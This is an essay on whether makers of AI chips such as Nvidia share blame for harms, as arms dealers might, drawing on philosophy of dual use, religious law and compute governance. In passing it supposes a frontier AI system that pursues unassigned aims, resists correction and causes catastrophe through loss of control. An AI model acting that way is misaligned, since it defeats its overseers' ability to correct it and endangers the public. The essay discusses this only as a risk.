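# Dual-use goods and the ethics of selling products with mostly benign uses: the case of AI chips

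## What is a dual-use good, and why are chipmakers compared to arms dealers?

A dual-use good is a product that can serve both acceptable and seriously harmful ends. Ammonium nitrate is used in both fertilizer and bombs, and a centrifuge that enriches uranium for a power station can, with more work, enrich it for a warhead. In recent years, some politicians and people in the AI industry have also described the processors on which companies train and run AI systems as dual-use goods. Nvidia, an American company, is the largest maker of these processors. Its chips also render graphics for video games, help hospitals reconstruct scans and let laboratories simulate molecules.

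Some people think the most capable AI systems could cause a catastrophe. If that risk is serious, it matters whether the firms that supply the hardware would share the blame. Most people would say that an arms dealer who sells to anyone with money bears some of the blame for what the buyers do. It is much less clear whether a chipmaker bears the same kind of blame, or whether the use of its chips in games and hospitals makes its case different.

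### The chips and their arithmetic

A central processing unit (CPU) works through varied instructions quickly, a few at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Engineers developed GPUs for video games, because a screen has millions of pixels and each needs a similar small calculation to set its colour. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's president and chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that a CPU is like a Cadillac, which anybody can drive well, and a GPU is more like a Formula 1 car. Programs normally use both, with the CPU running the program and sending the repetitive arithmetic to the GPU. By Huang's account, this can make a suitable application a hundred or two hundred times faster.

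Much of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying a list of numbers by it gives a new list whose entries are weighted sums of the old ones. For example, to rotate the point (3, 1) a quarter-turn anticlockwise around the origin, a game multiplies it by the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The first new coordinate is 0 × 3 + (−1) × 1 = −1 and the second is 1 × 3 + 0 × 1 = 3, so the point moves to (−1, 3). The game does this for every corner of every object, dozens of times a second, and the corners can all be calculated at the same time because no result depends on another.

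Medical imaging involves the same kind of sum. A CT scanner records how much of each X-ray beam the body absorbs, and each reading is a weighted sum of the densities along the beam's path. One common way to reconstruct the picture is to start with a guess, multiply it by the table of weights, compare the result with the readings, correct the guess and repeat. In drug discovery, a simulation of a molecule binding to a protein computes the forces among many thousands of atoms, moves each atom a tiny step and starts again. Less of this is strictly matrix multiplication, but it also consists of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions that can run side by side. A language model turns each fragment of text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, which mostly multiply them by very large matrices. The entries in those matrices are the model's parameters, and a large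 model has hundreds of billions of them. A single multiplication looks the same whether it is part of a game, a scan or a chatbot.

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built or adapted for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are both AI chips, but they differ in how specialised they are. Patel described the TPU as a big grid for predictable matrix multiplications, which saves the chip area that a GPU uses to manage irregular tasks. Huang answered that matrix multiplication is only part of AI, and that people who invent new kinds of model need a chip they can program freely. Even a data-centre GPU differs greatly from the card in a gaming computer. At a Stanford event reported by SIEPR, the university's economic policy institute, Huang spoke of a "chip" that was really a 70-pound system of 35,000 parts, priced at a quarter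 of a million dollars.

Companies use these machines mainly for training and inference. Training produces the model. Software feeds the model a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. The software then measures the error, calculates how much each parameter contributed to it, and adjusts all the parameters slightly. This process repeats over trillions of fragments and is usually followed by further rounds of training, for example on problems with checkable answers. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. The parameters stay fixed, and the model produces its reply one fragment at a time.

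By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each fragment of text, and inference takes two. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion fragments, therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, while an answer of a thousand fragments takes about 2 × 10¹⁴. The training run uses as much arithmetic as 30 billion answers, which is what a billion people would use in a month by asking one question a day. Training and inference are both large uses of chips, but frontier training, the computation that produces the most capable models, needs thousands of accelerators wired closely together for weeks or months because they must keep exchanging adjustments to the model. Inference divides more easily among smaller groups. Most accelerators can do either job.

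### Four ways to define dual use

In trade law, a dual-use good is usually a product with both civilian and military uses. The US Export Administration Regulations count uses in terrorism and weapons of mass destruction alongside military ones, according to the *Dual-Use Readiness Model* from MIx, an innovation programme at MIT. International non-proliferation law has no single criterion for dual use. Some of its instruments distinguish civil from military uses, others distinguish peaceful from non-peaceful ones, and in some cases the classification depends on the user's intention.

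AI chips are dual-use in the trade lawyer's sense, since they have both civilian and military uses. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons* lists intelligence analysis, autonomous systems and simulation among the military applications, and mentions Chinese universities with close ties to the arms industry that acquired servers containing Nvidia's A100 chips. But this definition leaves out the harm that civilian use could cause. Frontier training is a civilian activity, done mostly by private companies in order to sell chatbots and coding assistants. If one of them trained a system that pursued aims nobody had given it, resisted correction and did enormous damage, the chips would still count as having had a purely civilian use.

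Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) use a broader definition, in which a dual-use technology can serve good, intended purposes but can also cause harm through misuse. They date serious attention to the problem from nuclear energy. This definition suits biology well. *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics*, a collection edited by Rappert and Selgelid (2013), has chapters on synthetic biology, crop diseases and an experiment with tuberculosis. In such work, whether a use is military or civilian often matters less than whether it heals or harms. But almost anything can be misused, and if the term covers kitchen knives and family cars, it no longer identifies goods that need special care.

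The philosopher Seumas Miller limits the term "dual-use" by scale. He reserves it for cases where the harmful purpose involves weapons, typically weapons of mass destruction, or where the intended harm is large even without a weapon. John Forge (2010), in *A note on the definition of “dual use”*, counts research, technologies and artefacts as the three kinds of thing that can be dual-use. He argues that an item should qualify only if people actually have the capacity and willingness to put it to bad ends, not merely because a bad use is possible. His provisional definition therefore takes account of threats and risks.

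Forge's approach is helpful with chips because it separates what is known from what is disputed. A small number of companies have the money and engineers for frontier training and are openly doing it. Their capacity and willingness are therefore not in doubt, but people disagree about how dangerous frontier training is.

Neither philosopher's definition quite fits. Miller writes of harm that someone aims at and Forge of bad ends, but a developer who loses control of a system has aimed at neither. The definition that best fits AI chips requires the possible harm to be large-scale, as Miller does, and the risk to be real, as Forge does, but doesn't require anyone to intend the harm. A good is dual-use if, given who can and will use it, one of its uses carries a serious risk of large-scale harm, whether deliberate or accidental. This wider definition may also cover valves for a hazardous chemical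 plant, which few people would have called dual-use before. That seems tolerable, since calling a product dual-use only means that its sale needs thought, and many such sales are proper.

### The comparison with weapons

The best-known version of the arms-dealer charge comes from inside the AI industry. In January 2026, the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told Bloomberg at Davos that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (*Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*, 2026). Amodei did not use the words "arms dealer", but his comparison casts the seller as one. He also had a stake in the matter. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia is a major investor in the company.

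Huang replied a few months later while speaking to a class at Stanford, where he called the analogy "stupid". "There are a billion people with Nvidia GPUs," he said, adding that he recommends them to his own children but doesn't recommend atomic bombs to anyone. The billion is a loose figure, since Huang had told Patel that several hundred million Nvidia GPUs were in service. Still, he has a point about individual chips, because nobody can destroy a city with a single graphics card as they could with a nuclear warhead.

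Pointing to the number of people who own a GPU is a weaker answer to what Amodei said, which concerned data-centre processors sold in quantity to one country. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware report suggested that one GPU is more like a thousandth of a percent of a bomb factory than a bomb. This analogy is better because the feared harm needs many chips working together, so the number of people who own one has little bearing on it.

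Patel, who said he was playing devil's advocate, made a more careful version of the comparison. He cited Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had just declined to release to the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including one that had been in OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, for 27 years. Patel argued that more chips would let a Chinese developer train such a model sooner and run more copies of it, and that a million automated hackers are worse than a thousand. He granted that a chip is not a nuclear weapon, but said "it enables a weapon of a kind". Huang answered that you could say the same of microprocessors, memory chips or electricity. Patel replied that the United States does restrict exports of the equipment for making the most advanced memory, so even an ordinary product can have part of its supply chain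 controlled.

These objections concern who gets the chips. Amodei does not object to selling accelerators to American developers, and his own company, Anthropic, depends on them. A wider charge would apply to Anthropic's suppliers as much as to anyone's. If frontier training carries a serious risk of catastrophe through accident or loss of control, that risk remains even when the buyer is American and law-abiding, and whoever supplies any frontier developer is supplying the means. Amodei has himself given some grounds for unease about developers in general. According to Quartz's summary, an essay he published in the same month argued that the prize is so attractive that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. A government can answer the narrow charge by refusing export licences for China, but that would not address the risk of supplying frontier developers elsewhere.

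### The general-purpose defence

Huang's remark about electricity is a short version of the usual reply to both charges. He gave a fuller version in December 2025 in a conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, which published it as *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025). He said that Nvidia is a platform on which others build, and that it makes no self-driving cars and discovers no drugs but works with every company that does. By his count, 300 million people play games on its hardware. He also said that the famous language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were four of the world's 1.5 million AI models, many of which deal with proteins, chemicals or the movements of robots.

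Written out as an argument, the general-purpose defence has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The product has many uses.
2. Most of those uses are benign.
3. The seller intends only the benign uses, or is indifferent among all the lawful ones.
4. If harm results, it is the buyer's act.
5. Therefore the seller is not to blame for the harm.

Each of the four premises needs testing, and so does an unstated one, because the conclusion does not follow from the four alone. Hardly anyone would excuse a pharmacist who sold a common and useful drug to a customer who had just announced a plan to poison someone with it. Yet the drug has many uses, most are benign, the pharmacist does not care which lawful use the buyer makes of it, and the poisoning would be the buyer's act. The defence therefore needs something like the principle that a seller is to blame for a buyer's harm only if the seller intends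 it, takes part in it, or deals in a product with mostly harmful uses. This is a strong principle, and the everyday form of the defence includes no argument for it.

Huang has two other replies that are easy to confuse with this one. He told Patel that China can make its own chips, so refusing to sell would achieve little, and that selling abroad keeps the world's developers on American technology. Either may be correct, but neither depends on the chips' other uses, so a missile manufacturer could make the same arguments.

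The third premise, in the version where the seller is merely indifferent, already seems to fit Nvidia poorly. Huang described the number of engineers his company has assigned to the AI laboratories as "insane", and said he was delighted to help OpenAI and Anthropic grow. Patel cited reports that Nvidia had invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. Nvidia wants its chips to be used for frontier training and works to increase that use. Huang would presumably answer that frontier training is itself a benign use, but then the defence depends much less on the gamers and hospitals than it first appeared to.

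## How does a general-purpose good differ from a weapon?

A missile manufacturer has a handful of customers, mostly governments, while Nvidia has many millions. This difference matters morally only if it affects the seller's aim, what the seller can tell about a buyer, or what other people would lose if the seller stopped trading. Philosophers of technology have written most about the seller's aim, and John Forge, whose definition of dual use depended on people's capacity and willingness to do harm, has based a case against weapons research on it.

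### Forge's case against designing weapons

Galliott and Forge (2021) disagree in *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* about whether engineers should work on weapons that choose their own targets. Jai Galliott, an ethicist who has worked for armed forces, thinks responsible engineers should build them, with safeguards. Forge thinks nobody should design weapons of any kind.

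Forge distinguishes three kinds of purpose. The primary purpose of an artefact is what its designer intends it to do, which for an assault rifle is to kill or injure people by shooting them. A derivative purpose depends on the primary one. For instance, a rifle can end a confrontation without being fired, but only because everyone present knows it could be. A secondary purpose is accidental, as when a soldier cheers up the barracks by putting a flower in the barrel. Forge holds that designers are always responsible for the primary purpose, and he thinks weapons are the only artefacts whose primary purpose is to kill.

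Forge then adds the moral principle that harming people, or providing new means of harming them, is wrong unless it prevents at least as much harm. A weapons designer therefore needs good reason to believe that the design will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. Forge thinks no designer can have such a reason, because a design can be copied for decades in places the designer never imagined. He considers it altogether justified that Soviet factories supplied T-34 tanks to fight the German invasion, but Soviet forces also used tanks of the same design to put down the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian revolution of 1956.

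Forge does not blame a weapon's designer for every death it causes. Paul Mauser designed a carbine in 1898, and Nazi killing squads carried it in the Soviet Union more than forty years later. Forge holds Mauser responsible for providing a means to kill, but not for those massacres, because he had no reason to expect that his weapon would be used in that war.

Galliott objected that this reasoning would condemn technology in general. Cars kill people too, and society regulates cars and drivers without forbidding anyone to design a new car. Forge replied that when a terrorist drives a truck into a crowd, nobody blames the truck's designer, because the truck's primary purpose is to haul goods. That is a good answer about deliberate attacks, but most road deaths are accidents that happen while people are driving their cars as the designers intended. Forge's three purposes don't account for these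 deaths, because nobody intended them. The same would be true of deaths in a catastrophe caused by losing control of an AI system.

By Forge's test, an AI chip is clearly not a weapon, but this helps the chipmaker less than one might expect. Like Kalashnikov, a chip designer cannot foresee every use of her design, so the two differ only in the primary purpose of what they design. *The Morality of weapons research*, an earlier article by Forge, described an engineer's responsibility more broadly, as extending to the uses people can make of the tools. Under that account, the chip designer would be responsible for more.

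Forge's argument also concerns the design of weapons rather than their sale. He would end all weapons research, but he judges the supply of weapons by its circumstances, so he can approve of the tank factories. His argument therefore does not by itself settle whether selling chips is wrong.

### Functions and use plans

Many products acquire uses that their original designers never intended, so it is not always obvious what a product is for. In *Produced to Use*, the philosophers Houkes and Vermaas (2009) answer this with the idea of a use plan, a series of actions, including actions with objects, by which someone reaches a goal. The plan for making coffee includes pouring water into a pot and putting grounds in a filter, and the percolator has its function relative to that plan. Vermaas and Houkes (2003), in *Developing Plans of Use*, had already described engineering design as starting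 from users' goals and then working out plans for reaching them.

Their full definition has three conditions. A person may treat some capacity of an object as its function, relative to a plan, if:

- she believes that the object has the capacity and that the plan works partly because of it;
- she can justify those beliefs;
- she has either passed the plan on to others, together with those beliefs, or received it with an assurance that its designer held them.

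The last condition separates an object's function from its other effects. Polluting is not a car's function, even though a car pollutes as reliably as it carries people, because no manufacturer gives buyers a plan for using it to pollute.

A product can have several functions in this sense. People take aspirin occasionally in a high dose for pain, and daily in a low dose to prevent blood clots. These are two well-established plans with different goals. Houkes and Vermaas would class opening a tin of paint with a screwdriver as alternative use, even though it works, because proper use follows a plan with social backing, typically one that recognised designers devised and passed on. A mobile phone has so many plans that its context of use is very open-ended.

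A GPU is more like the phone than the screwdriver, so Nvidia can't easily treat frontier training as a stray use of its products, like opening a paint tin with a screwdriver. The engineers Nvidia assigns to AI laboratories pass on a use plan when they show a laboratory how to run a training job across thousands of chips. Frontier training is now a proper use of data-centre GPUs, regardless of what the first GPUs were for.

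Nvidia does not pass on any plan for using its chips that has catastrophe as its goal, so catastrophe is not a function of the chip, just as pollution is not a function of the car. This helps Nvidia answer the accusation that it makes weapons. It may still be to blame, though, since governments hold car manufacturers to exhaust limits even though exhaust is not what a car is for.

### Neutral products and the people who sell them

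A popular way to bypass these questions is to say that tools are neutral and only their uses can be good or bad. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends this view at length in *Guns Don't Kill, People Kill* (2014). He argues that a product could contain a value only if someone could find the value by examining the product, and nobody can. One of his examples is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. According to a well-known story that some historians dispute, the planner Robert Moses built them low to keep out buses, and with them the Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport. Pitt asks his opponents to point to the racism in the blueprint, where they can find only measurements such as the height of the bridge.

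In *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, Miller proposes that a product embodies a value when a value-laden function requires certain physical features and those features have no other reasonable justification. Following the philosopher Eric Katz, he cites the furnaces of the Nazi death camps. They had extra chambers for speed, and they mixed the ashes of different people because there would be no funerals. Miller also argues that if some circuits in a phone's image processor had no use except to make selfies more flattering, the hardware would embody a view about how people ought to look.

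An ordinary GPU embodies nothing sinister by Miller's test, because its multipliers have plenty of other justifications, although hardware specialised for AI is a less simple case. Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, adds that the answer can change over time. He distinguishes the function the original designer intended from those later users intend. By most accounts, Alfred Nobel did not intend dynamite for killing people, but people have used it for that. If most later uses differ morally from the original one, Heyndels thinks the product may come to embody a different value. A GPU's mix of uses would then have some bearing on what kind of product it is, and its many benign uses would count in its favour.

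Even if Pitt is right that all products are neutral, this does almost nothing to excuse the seller, because his thesis is about objects and selling is something people do. Pitt himself wants people not to blame machines for their own choices. Heyndels rejects his thesis but also holds people responsible, including designers who did not look into the harm their products might do. Miller observes that weapons companies and dealers already appeal to neutrality to escape responsibility for what their weapons do. If that appeal excused chip sellers, it would excuse weapons sellers too, since Pitt's thesis also covers guns, which he mentions in his title.

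### Old rules for makers and sellers

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas addresses the question while discussing women's clothing. He considers an argument that if adornment were a mortal sin, the people who make adornments would also be sinning. His reply, in the translation on New Advent's *Question 169. Modesty in the outward apparel*, sorts crafts into three groups. If people cannot use a product without sin, as with idols, its maker sins. If people can use it well or badly, as with swords and arrows, its maker does not sin. If people mostly use it badly, the craft is still not unlawful in itself, but the governing authority should abolish it, a view Aquinas takes from Plato.

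Aquinas does not draw a line between weapons and other goods in this passage. He groups swords with products that have both good and bad uses, so a swordsmith can make the same defence that Huang makes for GPUs. The proportion of bad uses matters to Aquinas, but as a reason for the ruler to act, and it does not make the craftsman a sinner. He is also judging the practice of a craft rather than a particular sale, so the passage does not excuse a swordsmith who sells to a man on his way to commit a murder.

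The rabbis of the Mishnah, a collection of Jewish law compiled around the year 200, ruled on particular sales. Biblical law required the land of Israel to lie fallow every seventh year. People could not farm, but they could gather whatever grew by itself for their households, because it was ownerless. The rabbis had to decide what a craftsman could sell that year to someone who might break the law. In the text on Sefaria's *Jerusalem Talmud Sheviit.5.3*, he may not sell a plough, yoke, winnowing fork or axe, but he may sell a sickle or cart. The principle is that he may not sell a tool that serves only forbidden work, but may sell one that also serves permitted work. The commentator Bartenura explains, in *Mishnayos Sheviis Perek 5 Mishnah 6*, that the buyer of a sickle may want to cut ownerless grain and take it home to feed the family.

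A potter may sell five oil jars and fifteen wine jars, because that is about as much as a person brings home from ownerless produce. The House of Shammai forbade the sale of a ploughing cow, but the House of Hillel allowed it because the buyer might slaughter it. A neighbour may sell such a person produce even at sowing time, and may change money for him while knowing that he has workers. However, *Mishnayos Sheviis Perek 5 Mishnah 8* forbids all of these if he states an unlawful purpose.

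Later rabbis, whose discussion Sefaria prints after the Mishnah, took the ban on selling ploughs to cover buyers suspected of breaking the sabbatical law. From the rule about tools with both permitted and forbidden uses, they inferred that a seller may deal with a buyer whose habits he doesn't know. They also discussed a man who sells an ox that turns out to gore. They presumed that a sharecropper bought it for ploughing and a butcher for slaughter. Two of the rabbis disagreed about whether the buyer could get a refund only when he was a broker, who might resell the ox for either purpose.

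A plough is not a weapon, and using one is lawful in six years out of seven. The rabbis start from a position close to the general-purpose defence, but they treat it as a presumption that a large order, a bad reputation or the buyer's own words can overturn. They also do not require the innocent use to be the usual one. The House of Hillel allowed the sale of ploughing cattle because the buyer might slaughter them, even though, according to a remark in the later discussion, people do not usually do so. Aquinas's ruler, by contrast, has to consider what most buyers do.

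### What the chipmaker can say

A chipmaker has three moral advantages over an arms dealer. One is that chips are not designed to cause harm. Engineers improve a missile by making it better at destroying its target, but nobody at Nvidia improves a chip by making it more likely that people will lose control of an AI model. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the company's ordinary work is directed at harm, but it doesn't address the complaint that the company is careless about a harm nobody wants.

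The sale of a general-purpose good is also much weaker evidence of what the buyer intends. Suppose that 100 people in a city of a million are planning attacks, and all of them buy what they need. If they need rocket launchers, and 100 collectors also buy one, half of the buyers are attackers. If they need vans, and 50,000 other people buy vans that year, about one buyer in 500 is an attacker. A van dealer who knows nothing else about a customer therefore has little reason for suspicion, and neither does a shop that sells graphics cards. But when a company sells ten thousand data-centre accelerators to an AI laboratory, the buyer's purpose is plain.

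Finally, a chipmaker that refused all sales would hurt far more innocent people than a missile manufacturer that did the same. Hospitals, laboratories and Nvidia's millions of gamers would lose their equipment. The loss of missiles would affect fewer people, although it might badly hurt a country under invasion. This is a reason not to refuse everyone, but it does not justify supplying one sort of buyer if the chipmaker can turn that sort away and still serve the rest.

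### Where the contrast fails

Weapons have legitimate uses too. Forge accepts that defence and deterrence can justify supplying them, although he thinks they can't justify designing them. Galliott would add that a weapon with AI might recognise the Red Cross symbol and call off a strike. For some weapons, the overwhelming majority of units are even used peacefully. States have built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and used two in war, while most of the others did nothing except deter. If sellers were excused whenever most units of their product were used peacefully, someone who sold warheads would be excused too.

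People must object to more than the product when they condemn arms dealers, since hardly anyone objects to the factories that made tanks to fight the German invasion. The usual accusation is that a dealer sells to anyone with money and does not care what happens next. Someone who sells vans or computer chips can be at fault in the same way.

Harmless goods can also be indispensable to a wrong. A column of tanks needs diesel as much as it needs shells, so a merchant who fuels the tanks knowing that the crews are about to shell a town contributes as much as the man who brought the ammunition. His contribution is no smaller because most diesel goes into tractors and lorries. Similarly, a laboratory cannot do frontier training without thousands of accelerators, and the cards in gamers' computers do not reduce what those accelerators contribute. But contribution alone is not enough for blame,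 or the laboratory's electricity company would be in the same position as Nvidia.

The difference usually depends on what the seller knows, and a seller can know the purpose of a particular sale whatever the product is. Under the Mishnah's rule, even changing a few coins for a man is forbidden once he has said he wants them for a forbidden purpose. Frontier AI developers say openly what they want their chips for, but their case differs in a way that favours the chipmaker. A farmer who says he will sow in the seventh year is announcing the offence itself, while the developers are announcing a lawful project that some people think may end in catastrophe. Their supplier knows of a disputed risk, which is more like knowing that a customer drives recklessly than knowing that he is driving to a murder. It would still be wrong for the supplier to ignore the risk if it is serious.

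The arms-dealer charge contains two complaints. The first is that the company makes its living by selling instruments of harm. This depends on the kind of product, and it fails against a maker of GPUs. The second is that the company knowingly gives particular buyers what they need for a dangerous undertaking. This depends on what the company knows and how much it contributes, so the company cannot rebut it by pointing to the chip's other uses. The kind of product still affects how much a seller has to find out before making a sale. For example, a van dealer can reasonably sell to a stranger without asking any of the questions a rocket launcher dealer would have to ask.

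## Do arguments about dual-use research apply to manufactured goods?

Most philosophical writing about dual use is about biologists rather than sellers, although the term was first applied to goods. According to a letter in *Limits of Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018), people used the term in its trade-law sense before 2001, and the broader sense arose after an experiment on mice in Australia.

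Some definitions now exclude goods. Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, describes a problem that arises only for people deciding whether to create or spread scientific knowledge. By that definition, Nvidia has no dual-use problem, however its customers use its chips. But whether the arguments about research apply to chips depends on which features of knowledge those arguments rely on and whether chips share them, not on how the problem is defined.

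### The biologists' dilemma

*Ethical and Philosophical Consideration of the Dual-use Dilemma in the Biological Sciences* (Miller and Selgelid, 2007) gives the fullest account of the dilemma. A researcher typically intends only good, such as developing a new treatment. But other people may steal a dangerous organism from her laboratory or use her results to make a weapon. Continuing her work may therefore help a murderer, but stopping may deprive patients of a cure.

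One example of dual-use research is an Australian attempt to make an infectious contraceptive for mice, which periodically breed out of control in parts of the country. Scientists added a single gene to a mild mousepox virus and accidentally made it lethal. According to *Dual-use decision making*, the modified virus killed all the ordinary mice, all the vaccinated mice and 60% of those with genetic resistance. The result, published in 2001, was alarming because smallpox is a related virus, and a similar change might let it overcome vaccination. Anyone who wanted to try this would first need smallpox, which officially exists in only two secure facilities.

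Miller and Selgelid then ask who should decide which experiments go ahead, who may publish the results, and what licences, training and security checks to require. They compare five arrangements, from the loosest to the strictest:

1. Individual scientists and editors decide everything.
2. Committees within universities and companies decide which experiments may proceed, and the government regulates only physical safety.
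3. The committees keep that power, but licences, training and security checks become compulsory.
4. An independent authority of scientists, security experts and ethicists has the last word on experiments and publication.
5. The government has the last word.

They reject the first, second and fifth, and think either of the others could be justified. Their main objection to leaving scientists alone is that scientists aren't security experts and have careers to advance by publishing. The mousepox team could not have judged the danger properly, because estimating the chance of terrorists obtaining smallpox required classified information. Their objection to full government control is that officials tend to overvalue security at the expense of free inquiry.

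Miller and Selgelid say less about business, but they want more oversight of it. For example, they think firms that synthesise genes to order should have to report requests involving organisms that could serve as weapons of mass destruction. Such a firm is much more like a chipmaker than the mousepox team is, because it delivers a physical product and sees each order before filling it.

### When the material is the bottleneck

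Forge's division of dual-use items into research, technologies and artefacts helps show what changes when the item is a product. Research is an activity that leads to technology, by which he means knowledge of how to make things, and people use that knowledge to produce artefacts. In his chapter in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, he points out that people can physically contain ammonium nitrate but not the knowledge of how to manufacture it. Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate the supply of the compound because it can be used in bombs, even though Forge notes that the basic chemistry is at first-year level. A government that fails to stop one shipment can still control the next, but it can't take back knowledge of how to make a weapon once that knowledge has spread.

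Unlike with fertilizer, knowing how advanced chips work is only a small part of being able to make them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) explains that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes and that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A rival that had read everything published about those machines could still be years from building one.

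Nuclear weapons have a similar bottleneck. Nicholas Evans, also writing in Rappert and Selgelid's collection, discusses the Fink Report, an influential American report of 2004 that argued nuclear controls would not suit biology. Bomb-makers need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both costly to produce. Inspectors can count them and detect their radiation from a distance. Pathogens mostly occur in nature, grow cheaply and multiply, so nobody can keep a reliable inventory of them.

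Evans thinks the report overstated this contrast, because weapons material is a small part of what is dangerous in nuclear science. He tells the story of David Hahn, a seventeen-year-old American who tried to build a nuclear reactor in his mother's potting shed, using radioactive material from smoke detectors, camping lanterns and antique clocks. Hahn failed, but he created a hazard that required an official clean-up. The shops that sold him smoke detectors had no reason to worry. A buyer could similarly try to collect accelerators through many small orders under different names, although the building that housed them would be harder to hide.

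Chips are more like uranium than like pathogens in this respect. Sastry and colleagues develop the analogy, and note that some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each dual-use item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, has between 6 and 59. They add that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, since it does the processing. Unlike uranium, it also gives off no radiation for customs officers to detect. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) stressed that AI has nothing like the sharp division between civil and military nuclear programmes.

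AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) rejects the analogy. It argues that AI has no input as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, because smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese manufacturers may catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. These are strong objections to a plan for stopping the spread of AI over decades, but they do less to excuse a supplier, whose responsibility depends on what it can do now. A chipmaker that can't prevent all smuggling can still refuse to sell to a buyer who seems likely to do harm with the chips.

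### Knowledge and chips compared

Any number of people can use the findings in the mousepox paper at once, but a chip has limited computing capacity. While it is training a language model, it cannot reconstruct medical scans. When chips are scarce, filling one order delays another, so a chipmaker is already choosing among uses. Turning away a frontier AI developer might then leave more chips for hospitals, though it might leave fewer in the long run if the largest orders pay for new factories.

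Sellers can also exclude people, which authors can rarely do after publication. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it by disconnecting it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws the same contrast between computing power and data, but warns that current policies assume hardware controls are feasible without demonstrating it. Some information can be controlled too. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about half a million volunteers, decides which researchers may see it, and *Consent and its discontents* (2025) identifies that decision as the point where UK Biobank can prevent misuse. The important difference is therefore between things a supplier can still withhold and things anyone can copy.

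The mousepox team made a single decision to publish, which nobody could reverse, whereas a chipmaker makes decisions about sales all year. If it learns in March that a laboratory has abandoned its safety precautions, it can refuse the laboratory's order in April. The chips it delivered in February will keep working, but a frontier developer needs new ones continually. A scientist can often plead that she couldn't have known what her paper would lead to, but a chipmaker loses that excuse once it has evidence of what its customer is doing.

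Scientists rarely know who will read their work. Douglas uses "scientific isolationism" for the view that scientists may make decisions about research without morally judging its likely uses. Even if this view suits a physicist whose work may have no application for fifty years, it suits a chipmaker badly, because a chipmaker knows who has placed a large order and usually why. But chipmakers don't always know who uses their chips. Some chips pass through resellers, and most AI development takes place on rented chips, so the manufacturer may know the cloud company but not the developer.

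Restricting knowledge and restricting goods also take away different freedoms. Miller and Selgelid treat freedom of inquiry as a human right, with a presumption against government interference. They call free enterprise an important social good and are readier to regulate it. A chipmaker that turns down an order loses revenue but doesn't silence anyone. Still, chips are tools of inquiry, and a university team without accelerators can't run its protein simulations, even if it is free to publish them. The seller's size matters too. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. When a company that dominant refuses to sell, the refusal has much of the effect of a ban, and the buyer has no right of appeal.

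A reader who has understood the mousepox result needs nothing more from the people who discovered it, whereas an AI cluster needs electricity, cooling, replacement parts and new software to keep running. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 20,000 H100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding storage and networking. A chipmaker that sends engineers and spare parts is still contributing months after delivery, so it can respond to a problem by withdrawing that help without cancelling any sale.

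### What follows for the seller

A chipmaker has more control over its products than a scientist has over published research, so it bears more responsibility for how they are used. Miller and Selgelid's case against leaving decisions to individual scientists is also stronger when a company decides, because Nvidia gains billions of dollars from sales, while scientists gain reputation from publishing. Nvidia's engineers know what a cluster can do, but that doesn't make them good judges of whether a developer's precautions are adequate, just as virologists weren't good judges of who might possess the smallpox virus. The main objection to government control is the loss of free inquiry, which is less of a concern with a rule about large hardware sales. Anyone who supports compulsory licences for dangerous virus research would need a special reason to oppose them for frontier-scale computing. The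 obvious reason is that frontier training may be much less dangerous, but that concerns the level of risk, not the difference between knowledge and goods.

Restrictions on goods can still do damage. Miller and Selgelid worry that controls on biology would delay work on vaccines and other defences, and the same could happen with chips. Sastry and colleagues expect that risky AI capabilities will eventually need so little computing power that they can run on hardware nobody can control, and they think people will need more powerful computers to prepare defences. A chipmaker that refused every large order would obstruct this defensive work as well as dangerous work. Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer-scale hardware from controls, which would protect gamers but not a medical laboratory that needs a large cluster.

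If a company refuses a sale, a rival may also make it instead. Scientists face a similar problem, and Evans's best example is from 1939. The physicist Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot in Paris to keep their results on nuclear chain reactions secret. Fermi reluctantly agreed, on condition that others did the same. Joliot refused, saying that withholding publication would let Hitler destroy another liberty. After the results appeared, the German military began to investigate a chain-reaction weapon. One scientist's refusal defeated the plan, because a discovery has to be published only once to become known.

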